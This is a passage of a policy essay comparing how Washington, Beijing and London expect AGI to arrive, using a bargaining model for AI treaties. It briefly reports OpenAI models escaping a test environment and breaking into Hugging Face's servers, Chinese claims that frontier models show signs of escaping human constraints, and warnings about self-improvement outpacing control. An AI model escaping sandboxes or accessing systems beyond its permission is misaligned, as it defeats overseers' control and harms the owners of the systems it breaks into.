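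Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies on the same day. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitments are voluntary. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

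*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines cover paperwork and staffing. The administration was responding to a run of safety failures, and outside audits of existing models would be useful whether superintelligence, in the usual sense, was two years away or thirty.

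The accord and the order therefore give little indication of when officials expect decisive AI, but they show that the White House now takes present systems more seriously than Sacks did in 2025. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Task Force, which oversees the audits, so he is in charge of the government's secret assessments and also deals with the companies.

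### How wide the range is

Buchanan came nearest to giving a forecast, and even his remark needs interpretation. For the others, any date has to come from the reader.

| Official | Explicit statement about timing | Possible inference |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, 2025 | The next administration would have to deal with it | More likely than not by January 2029 |
| Krishnan, while at the White House | The idea of imminent AGI had been "proven wrong" | Unlikely within five years |
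| Sacks, August 2025 | No rapid takeoff so far | AGI not close, and no single developer likely to dominate |
| Kratsios, January 2026 | None | AGI not central to his planning |
| Bessent, July to October 2026 | None | Great abundance within a working lifetime |
| Trump, September 2026 | A "new era" has begun | None, because the term covers all AI |

The views in the first two rows differ widely when put into rough numbers. If Buchanan thought there was at least an even chance over the four years to January 2029, he was assuming at least about 16 per cent a year, or 58 per cent over five years. Krishnan gave no figure, but since he considers imminent AGI disproved, he might put the chance within five years at 10 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year. The two advisers would then be almost as far apart as the two imaginary governments that put the yearly chance of decisive AI at 20 and 2 per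 cent.

These conversions are guesses, and the two men may have had different events in mind. They also served different presidents, so the range within the Trump administration at any one time may be smaller. But Transformer describes the administration's members as divided on whether AGI is imminent, and nobody now in office has published an estimate that would narrow the range.

The difference is large enough to change the outcome of a negotiation. Suppose the United States is state A in the two-timeline model. A president who accepts Buchanan's estimate and thinks AGI would be decisive will want about 0.645 of the prize in return for a five-year halt. A president who accepts Krishnan's estimate will settle for 0.525, or for 0.50 if he also doubts that AGI would be decisive. A rival that put the chance at 10 per cent would concede up to 0.625, so it could reach a deal with the second president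 but not the first, even though the technology and the rival's own beliefs were the same in both cases. The rival would then have to worry about the next election, since a new president with a shorter timeline might decide that the United States had given up its lead for too little.

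## What Beijing expects

Chinese planning documents contain many more dates than American ones, but these are deadlines for China rather than forecasts about AI. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal in 2017 for the country to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the council added targets for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The current Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026.

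| Document | Date | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | 2030 | China is the world's primary centre of AI innovation |
| "AI Plus" guidelines, 2025 | 2027 | More than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications |
| "AI Plus" guidelines, 2025 | 2030 | More than 90 per cent adoption of the same |
| "AI Plus" guidelines, 2025 | 2035 | China has entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |
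| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | Explore pathways towards "general AI", with no date for reaching it |

Beijing's targets for AI adoption are compatible with any belief about what the best systems will be able to do, because adoption depends on prices, habits and rules. Foreign readers can easily read too much into these targets. *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan*, a Particle.news summary, describes the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy, but the guidelines apply the figure to devices and agents. A country where almost everyone had an AI assistant on their phone could go a long way towards meeting it even if AI made no further progress. Decisive AI could also arrive in one guarded data centre while most Chinese companies were still learning to use chatbots.

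The 2035 goal is slightly more informative. A government that gave decisive AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year would have put the chance of its arriving by 2035 at nearly 90 per cent, and would probably have planned for more than an intelligent economy by then. But Chinese officials routinely set long-range targets whatever they expect, so the goal is only weak evidence that they expect a long timeline.

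### One phrase with two translations

The Five-Year Plan has half a sentence on general AI. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government encourages work on agents, robots and swarms of AI systems "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, as quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively", so the original is a little weaker than the translation.

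The original term is 通用人工智能, whose first two characters can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer to AGI or to a system that does many ordinary jobs reasonably well. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used it in the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and either meaning was plausible. According to ChinaTalk, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained a couple of months later that the term contrasted with specialised AI and that the technology it described was still at an early stage.

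In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, Qian argues that the modest reading of 通用人工智能 was safe in 2017 but no longer is. The new plan deals separately with "general-purpose large models", which suggests that the term now means something other than such models. The argument is good because China already has general-purpose models, and its planners would not need to explore a path to them.

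Other specialists read the same words differently. In *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and contrasts it with American definitions that emphasise human-like intelligence. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University goes further. Three months after the plan came out, he wrote in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". But Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document.

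Even if Qian is right, the plan conveys little urgency about AGI. The government promises "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for integrated circuits and several other technologies, but it plans only to explore general AI and to study the feasibility of very large computing clusters. A list of frontier projects puts chips, software and interpretability research under AI, but puts the item closest to AGI, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", under brain science. Trivium China suggests that officials may doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

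Costigan notes that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's work report for 2026, and infers that officials see it as a goal some years away. That seems reasonable, but they could expect AGI in 2028 or in 2045.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, says China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are convinced of AI's importance but do not organise their policy around AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he says they want AI in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, much as they earlier wanted the internet there. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a shared race "misleading" and says China puts long-term development first.

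Much of the evidence for this view concerns spending. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the announced AI spending of four American companies at $650 billion for 2026. It describes Chinese companies as competing mainly to make models cheaper, get more people to use them and build them into cars, phones and robots. ChinaTalk staged a debate in early 2025 between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic notes that an early national AI "megaproject" had only about $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later invited bids for work on 通用人工智能, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips and put the subject in the same funding round as the metaverse.

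The Believer cites a five-year Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). The Skeptic replies that this comes to $28 billion a year for everything from chips to drones and new materials, while the American Stargate project planned to spend $100 billion a year on computing alone. The Believer also blames American export controls for the lack of giant Chinese computing clusters. But China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and scattered them among many small data centres. The Skeptic concludes that China lacked someone with enough faith in AGI to bring the chips together.

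ChinaTalk's anonymous author judges that the Skeptic wins, especially on government policy, and finds no clear evidence that senior officials believed in short timelines.

The opposing view is that China is pursuing AGI by several routes at once. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but argues that China has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. The routes include large language models, AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and AI in machines that learn from their surroundings. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati likewise expects planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces.

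One of these routes has had state support for years. The computer scientist Zhu Songchun returned from the United States in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院). Its brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) records that the institute set up a national key laboratory for AGI with Peking University in 2023. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl, as the world's first general intelligent agent, and the Beijing city government mentioned Tong Tong in its annual work report.

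The Believer adds that several local governments have announced their own AGI programmes. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". The Skeptic answers that the local programmes still emphasise health care, city management and self-driving cars.

Both cases can be right, because a government can pursue AGI without expecting it soon. The Five-Year Plan also supports experiments in nuclear fusion, and nobody takes this to mean that Beijing expects cheap fusion power by 2030. Beijing is backing several routes to AGI, including some that depend on progress in neuroscience. A government might do this if it thought AGI was possible but had no idea when or how it would come, though it would be an odd way to prepare for a race that might end in three years.

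Some company leaders, by contrast, openly aim for AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it his company's ultimate goal. Some Chinese developers are also taking what American laboratories would regard as steps towards it. Qian reports that the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that by February 2026 AI was writing 80 per cent of the new code at MiniMax. Neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement, but others have since become more open. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that Chinese companies now tend to expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, a foreign government that relied on what their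 executives say would think Beijing expects decisive AI sooner than it does.

### AGI with a body

Some of the apparent gap between American and Chinese timelines comes from different ideas of what AGI is. In American laboratories, the usual picture is software that learns to write better software. Many Chinese scientists think intelligence also requires a body. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), describes a loop in which a model first learns language, images and how the physical world behaves. It then gets "hands and feet", acts on the world, and learns from the result.

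Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered such research in China in the 1980s, divides the path to AGI into three stages. Language models first interact with people, then AI agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally machines interact with the physical world. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction last. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 at a meeting Xi chaired, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. There is no consensus, though. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation.

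Qian expects this loop to close much more slowly than the American one because robots have to move through the world in real time, and they break. *大模型及其发展趋势*, an undated text from the Tsinghua research institute AIR, says that true AGI may be ten or even twenty years away. That estimate may partly reflect a stricter test for what counts as AGI, though an American could take it for deep scepticism about the technology.

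Suppose an American official and a Chinese official both see a 60 per cent chance that, within five years, AI will match people at nearly everything they do on a computer, and a 10 per cent chance that robots will match people in kitchens, factories and hospitals by then. If the American uses "AGI" to mean the first and the Chinese official uses it to mean the second, the American will put the chance of AGI at 60 per cent and the Chinese official will put it at 10 per cent, although they agree about both events. Asking about each event separately would quickly clear this up.

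But the two officials may disagree about which event would be decisive. If the Chinese official thinks lasting power comes from factories and can't come from software alone, then 10 per cent really is that official's estimate for decisive AI. With the figures in the two-timeline model, China (state B) would then concede at most 0.625 of the prize, while the United States (state A) would want 0.65. If the Chinese official thinks AI on computers would be enough, China would concede up to 0.75. A negotiator should therefore ask how each kind of AI would change the balance of power, as well as when it might arrive.

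Qian suspects the chip shortage helps explain the Chinese theory. If self-improving software leads to AGI, the side with the most chips has a large advantage. A path through robots would favor China, because it has the factories and the slower pace would give its chip industry time to catch up. The theory may still be correct, and its supporters may sincerely believe it. But beliefs that suit a country's circumstances could change with them, for instance if Chinese laboratories obtained enough chips to try the American approach at full scale.

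Some Chinese experts prefer to ask whether AGI is worth pursuing. *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?* ("Is AGI the main direction for developing AI?") discusses when AGI might arrive but concludes that "trustworthy and usable AI" is the better goal. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need"), Fan (范, 2026), of a research centre under the industry ministry, writes that society needs general AI that it can govern, and that safety has to be part of a system's structure from the start. Someone who holds this view may expect AGI soon, expect it much later or have no timeline for it.

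### What leaders say about speed and control

Xi has spoken of AI's importance for years without saying when it would reach any particular level of capability. In 2018 he said that it would profoundly affect the economy, society and the international order. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that innovation in AI had entered an "unprecedentedly vigorous period", and asked how people could get along with "thinking machines", according to *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (Xinhua, 2026). He could have given that speech whether he expected AGI in 2028 or in 2050.

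Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's commission on science and technology, has said that China will not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic takes this as proof that Beijing isn't racing, while the Believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans. Even if sincere, Ding's statement would be weak evidence about when Beijing expects advanced AI, because it concerns how China intends to compete.

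Discussion of superintelligence in the official press began before Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026. In January the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng [彭 and 曾], 2026), a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. As late as June, however, an essay in the Party theory magazine 红旗文稿 described AI as a tool without a mind of its own. The essay, Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement.

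The tone had changed by late July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, published on the website of the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, Zhong (钟, 2026) wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI completely, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI may surpass human intelligence by 2030. But Zhong also gives the opposing view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and blames the incident on America's neglect of safety, a conclusion that would have suited Beijing whatever it expected from AI.

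Press coverage in September gave mixed evidence of what Beijing expects. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* relaying a warning from Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. The Five-Year Plan includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. But a columnist in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes China as rejecting "fearmongering" and worrying more that people will use AI to tear society apart.

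Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI that month. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. Existing AI can produce convincing propaganda and fake videos, so he could be very worried without expecting AGI.

The clearest change came in November, when a *Qiushi* article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a later summary on the journal's website, repeats the warning and adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the November article's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some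 readers thought the article expressed only the journal's own view. It did not propose slowing AI development.

The cause of the change is unclear. The summary mentions AI-driven attacks on water and power systems and faked recordings of politicians, but not Mythos or the autumn's mathematical results. Zhou (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, mentions Mythos 5, but as a competitor that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had beaten on a cybersecurity test. Zhou concludes that frontier models are improving much faster and that the gap between China and the United States is narrowing.

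An intelligence explosion would be sudden, but the warning gives no date for one. Not all Chinese experts want to prevent AI from improving itself. Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in November that AI should be free to improve itself but not to approve its own evolution, according to 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026). His rule would be useful now even if AGI were thirty years away.

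The *Qiushi* warning therefore suggests that Beijing takes the danger more seriously, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing expects decisive AI sooner. Either change would make a treaty easier to reach. In the two-timeline model, the two countries cannot agree if the United States puts the chance of decisive AI at 60 per cent and China puts it at 10 per cent. China would need to raise its estimate only to 20 per cent for its best offer to reach the 0.65 that the United States wants. A fairly small change of mind in Beijing could therefore make agreement possible, and foreigners could easily miss it.

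### Why public statements reveal so little

Chinese officials tell companies and the media what to emphasise. Costigan writes that AI companies, investors and journalists know they may discuss AGI but should not treat it as the country's only goal. Twenty articles stressing practical applications may therefore reflect one instruction rather than twenty independent judgements. Qian adds that scientists who want to work on AGI present it as part of AI Plus because that is what the state has promised to support.

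Under these conditions, a government's silence about AGI is weak evidence that it does not expect AGI soon. Suppose a government would stay silent 80 per cent of the time if it expected AGI soon and 95 per cent of the time if it did not. An observer who starts with even odds and hears nothing should lower the chance that the government expects AGI soon from 50 to 46 per cent. In a country where officials talk more freely, a government that expected AGI soon might stay silent only 30 per cent of the time. The same silence would then lower the chance to 24 per cent.

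A lack of strict rules for AGI is also weak evidence of what Beijing expects. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who contributed to the DigiChina forum, reads the Five-Year Plan as supporting "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks appear. Regulators who work this way might not act on AGI until it was very close, even if they expected it.

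Beijing has diplomatic reasons to say different things to different audiences. Playing down AGI might make Washington less anxious and less inclined to tighten its chip controls. Warning about human survival makes China look responsible, and the *Qiushi* article came out days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. The statements may still be sincere, but a government that believed in almost any AGI timeline could have made them.

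China's spending is harder to fake, but the chip shortage makes it difficult to interpret. A government that cannot buy enough advanced chips will spend less on computing than it would like, so low spending does not prove that it expects AGI late. Its choices about the chips it can get are more informative. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings.

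That decision fits an expectation that decisive AI is far off, by the same reasoning that applied to American export controls. A government that expected decisive AI before Chinese chips could catch up would want as many foreign chips as it could get, while one that expected it much later would have more reason to protect domestic manufacturers. The decision isn't conclusive, because Beijing may also have feared hidden weaknesses in the chips, or dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. A reversal would be easier to interpret. If Beijing began to buy every advanced chip available and gather them in a few very large clusters, it would be giving up some self-reliance for speed, which would be hard to explain unless it had come to expect decisive AI much sooner.

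## What London expects

The British government has published detailed descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030, but it has not said which it expects. Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is based in London but American-owned, and no laboratory under British control is close to building decisive AI. Britain's main asset is a state institute that tests other countries' models. If Washington and Beijing both trusted its results, they would have less to disagree about.

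AI developers did much to interest British officials in timelines. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he announced an AI Safety Institute and hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government said it did not want Britain and the world to be "caught off guard" by progress in AI.

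### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, prepared a paper for the summit with help from more than 50 experts. The paper included several scenarios for AI in 2030, which GO-Science later published in full. GO-Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how a wider group of more than 70 experts helped build the original scenarios.

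The team chose five important uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well states would cooperate. It gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations, and 13 were left after it removed the inconsistent ones. The experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. In one, AI disappoints. In another, a laboratory launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim.

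The experts were not choosing the most likely futures, so the presence of AGI in one of the five scenarios doesn't mean it has a one-in-five chance of happening. The scenarios were not an official view either. DSIT's *Frontier AI*, the science department's page for the summit papers, carries a notice that the papers do not represent government policy.

Shortly before the summit, the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), predicted that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could bring another significant jump in capability. The forecast covered the next eight months, and the companies had probably already planned the training, so it required much less guesswork than forecasting AGI does.

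The 2026 update, published in June, groups its five scenarios by how fast AI improves.

| Pace of progress | What the best AI can do by 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slows after 2028 | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Accelerates sharply | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Take-Off |

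AGI in its usual sense arrives by 2030 in three of the five scenarios, but GO-Science again gives no probabilities, which it says are outside the scope of the work. Its closest thing to a forecast is its lowest capability score, which still means systems "substantially more capable" than those of mid-2026, so GO-Science did not consider a future in which progress stops.

That lower limit may already be too low. In that scenario, AI supports scientific discoveries in 2030 but doesn't drive breakthroughs on its own. Five months after publication, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The scenario does have AI beating experts in fields where answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics, but AI remains poor at producing new insights.

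Take-Off describes decisive AI. In it, the United States controls the best systems, China is close behind, and even a small lead could leave an adversary "blind and defenceless through cyberwarfare". Washington gives Britain and its other partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance limited access several months late, and Britain loses much of its influence.

GO-Science wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline and test their policies against all five. This works well for cheap precautions that would help in most futures, such as better cyber defences. It is less useful for an expensive measure that helps only in Take-Off, because a minister has to judge how likely Take-Off is before deciding how much to spend.

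### Ministers decline to name a year

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 was at first more interested in growth. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published with its response in January 2025. In *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, Kyle (2025) linked the plan to a promise of a faster-growing and fairer economy.

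A month later the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government still thought AI might escape control, although the new name suggested a turn towards crime and national security. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle warned that the models themselves might be a source of danger, repeating a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a project that began at Bletchley. In his *Mansion House speech 2025* he called AI "the defining competitive advantage of this century", which could come true at any time in the next 75 years.

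His successor, Liz Kendall, was just as confident about AI's importance. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) called it "the engine of economic power and of hard power". She was speaking of the present, so her remark is little evidence of when she expected AGI.

Members of the House of Lords pressed for something more definite in early 2026. On 8 January they debated a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), which reproduces the official record). He called these "potential future risks" and gave no year in the passage they debated. An answer on 26 January, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), left open whether superintelligence was achievable at all. Three days later Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister,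 told peers nobody could be sure how AI would develop "over the next five, 10 or 20 years" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

On 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked the government when it thought superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was expected within "the next couple of years", although he had not said this. A few minutes later, Lord Ranger said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Leong corrected neither of them. When Lord Markham asked whether the government was preparing its own forecast, Leong replied with figures for its spending on AI. A foreign diplomat could cite the record of this exchange, in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), as evidence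 that London expected superintelligence in 2028, in 2030 or in the 2040s.

Ministers sounded more urgent by the autumn. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke in October of the moment "as we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). It is unclear whether he meant a level of capability or an era, because Trump had renamed all AI "Super Intelligence" two weeks earlier.

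Kendall was more specific after she left the post. In November, she wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that some experts expected self-improving AI and superintelligence "in the next few years if not before", and that time to prepare was running out. But she was still reporting what experts believed, and she called AI's eventual path uncertain.

Security officials have been more willing to give dates for narrower events. The National Cyber Security Centre has advised Britain to be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Existing models could probably carry out such an attack, so the warning is compatible with almost any timeline for AGI.

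### Measuring a trend and forecasting an arrival

AISI's numbers describe what models can already do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. One measure is the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete unaided, judged by how long they would take a human expert. The report estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months. In 2026 AISI found that it had been doubling every few months and that the doubling time was shrinking.

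Turning such a trend into a date takes several further assumptions. GO-Science cites a similar measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI. In March 2024, the best models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, that had risen to 12 hours, which means the length doubled roughly every three months. If that pace held, models would reach tasks that take a person a month (about 160 working hours) in early 2027. If each doubling took eight months instead, they would reach them in the second half of 2028.

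Even then, a forecaster would have to decide what the ability to do a month-long task implies. GO-Science warns that a model that succeeds on these tests may not work as independently on other tasks, and a model that fails half the time needs supervision. An American official might regard a model that can do a month of programming as nearly decisive, while a Chinese official who thinks power comes from factories might regard it as a useful tool. They could accept all of the institute's measurements and still disagree about timelines.

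AISI has also measured how far open models trail closed ones, which matters more to the balance of power than a doubling time. In 2026 it tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. Both performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The leading closed models are American, so the gap is a rough estimate of the American lead, and the change suggests that the lead was shrinking. But the estimate covers only cyber tasks, and American laboratories may have stronger models that they have not released.

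### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham had the letter published the next day. They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that evidence suggested this was speeding up development. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that they believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times, they also thought that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

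Much of the evidence came from the companies, and ai-monitor's German summary, *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), lists some of it. OpenAI's researchers each directed nearly six working days of AI labour per day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR, using the companies' internal data, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before. A government without its own leading laboratory can test a finished model but depends on others to learn how it was made.

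The letter brought British officials closer to a short timeline, but it doesn't commit them to one. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

De Zoete and Burnikell added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only "once it is already under way". If so, better measurements might not come in time to settle the disagreement between Washington and Beijing, and a treaty's milestone trigger might fire too late.

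### What British measurements could do for a negotiation

In the two-timeline model, state B puts the chance of decisive AI at 10 per cent and will not concede the 65 per cent of the prize that state A wants. Suppose British tests persuade B that there is an 80 per cent chance of AI that can do the work of a research team. How much this helps the two states agree depends on why B doubted that AI would be decisive.

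| B's original view | New chance of decisive AI | Most B will now concede |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI is unlikely (20 per cent), but has an even chance of being decisive | 40% | 0.70 |
| Such AI has an even chance of arriving, but is unlikely to be decisive (20 per cent) | 16% | 0.64 |

In the first case the tests make a treaty possible, but in the second they leave B just short of what A wants. Britain's evaluators could therefore help most with a government that doubts what AI will be able to do, and much less with one that thinks Fearon or Ding is right about what AI can change.

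B would also have to believe them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who cares only about peace is hard to trust, because it has reason to say whatever will produce a settlement. In this model, such a mediator would tell B that decisive AI was close, so that B would concede more, and tell A that it was far off, so that A would demand less. Publishing one set of results for both governments prevents this, but they could still suspect that Britain, which loses influence in Take-Off, wants everyone worried enough to sign an agreement.

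Washington has fairly good reasons to trust Britain's technical work. Since December 2025, Britain has coordinated a ten-member network, which includes the United States, that develops methods for testing AI. American companies also let the institute test their models. But the companies could withdraw their cooperation, and the American government has test results of its own, some of them classified. Even if it accepts British findings about a model, it may ignore British advice about a treaty.

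Beijing has more reason for doubt, because China is not in the network and Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the institute would publish a result that embarrassed Washington. Its finding that Chinese models were catching up is some evidence that it would, because a British official who wanted to flatter the Americans would have preferred the opposite. Chinese laboratories can also repeat the tests on their own open models if the institute shares enough of its methods. They can't do this for unreleased American models, for which an independent result would be most valuable.

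There is little public evidence that either government has changed its timeline because of British work. But Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and Kendall supports his idea of Britain as an "honest broker".

### Whether Britain acts on its own evidence

The British government has responded quite quickly to measurements of existing models. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, and AISI found it substantially more capable at cyberattacks than earlier models. By 16 April ministers had written to business leaders about the threat, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

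Ministers have been slower to act on the possibility of superintelligence. In the January debate, Lord Hunt urged Britain to lead efforts towards an international moratorium. Lloyd answered that Britain's safety depended on being competitive in AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) describes this argument as a way of dismissing the proposal. In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Cabinet Office replied by praising the institute's funding and expertise.

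Lloyd's argument is stronger if AI timelines are long. She pointed to a fund of more than £500 million for British AI companies. Kendall notes that American venture capitalists put $194 billion into AI in a single year, more than six times the total for Britain and the European Union. If decisive AI were two or three years away, the fund would have almost no effect on who built it. The fund could still be worthwhile if AI spreads through the economy over decades, or if the fund gives Britain a component that the leading countries need.

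The letter did produce a faster response. The day after receiving it, Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would negotiate while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Governments would agree that people must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene, that developers must be open about risks, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. They would also try to keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

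States don't need to agree on a timeline to accept these principles, because each would be useful with the models of 2026. That should make the compact easier to sign than a halt. But the G20 leaders do not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027. A government that thinks decisive AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year would see about a one-in-five chance of it arriving before the summit, while one that puts the yearly chance at 2 per cent could wait fairly comfortably. Burnham has said that the world can't wait for that summit, and he has promised that AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

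## Whether different timelines explain the record of US-China talks

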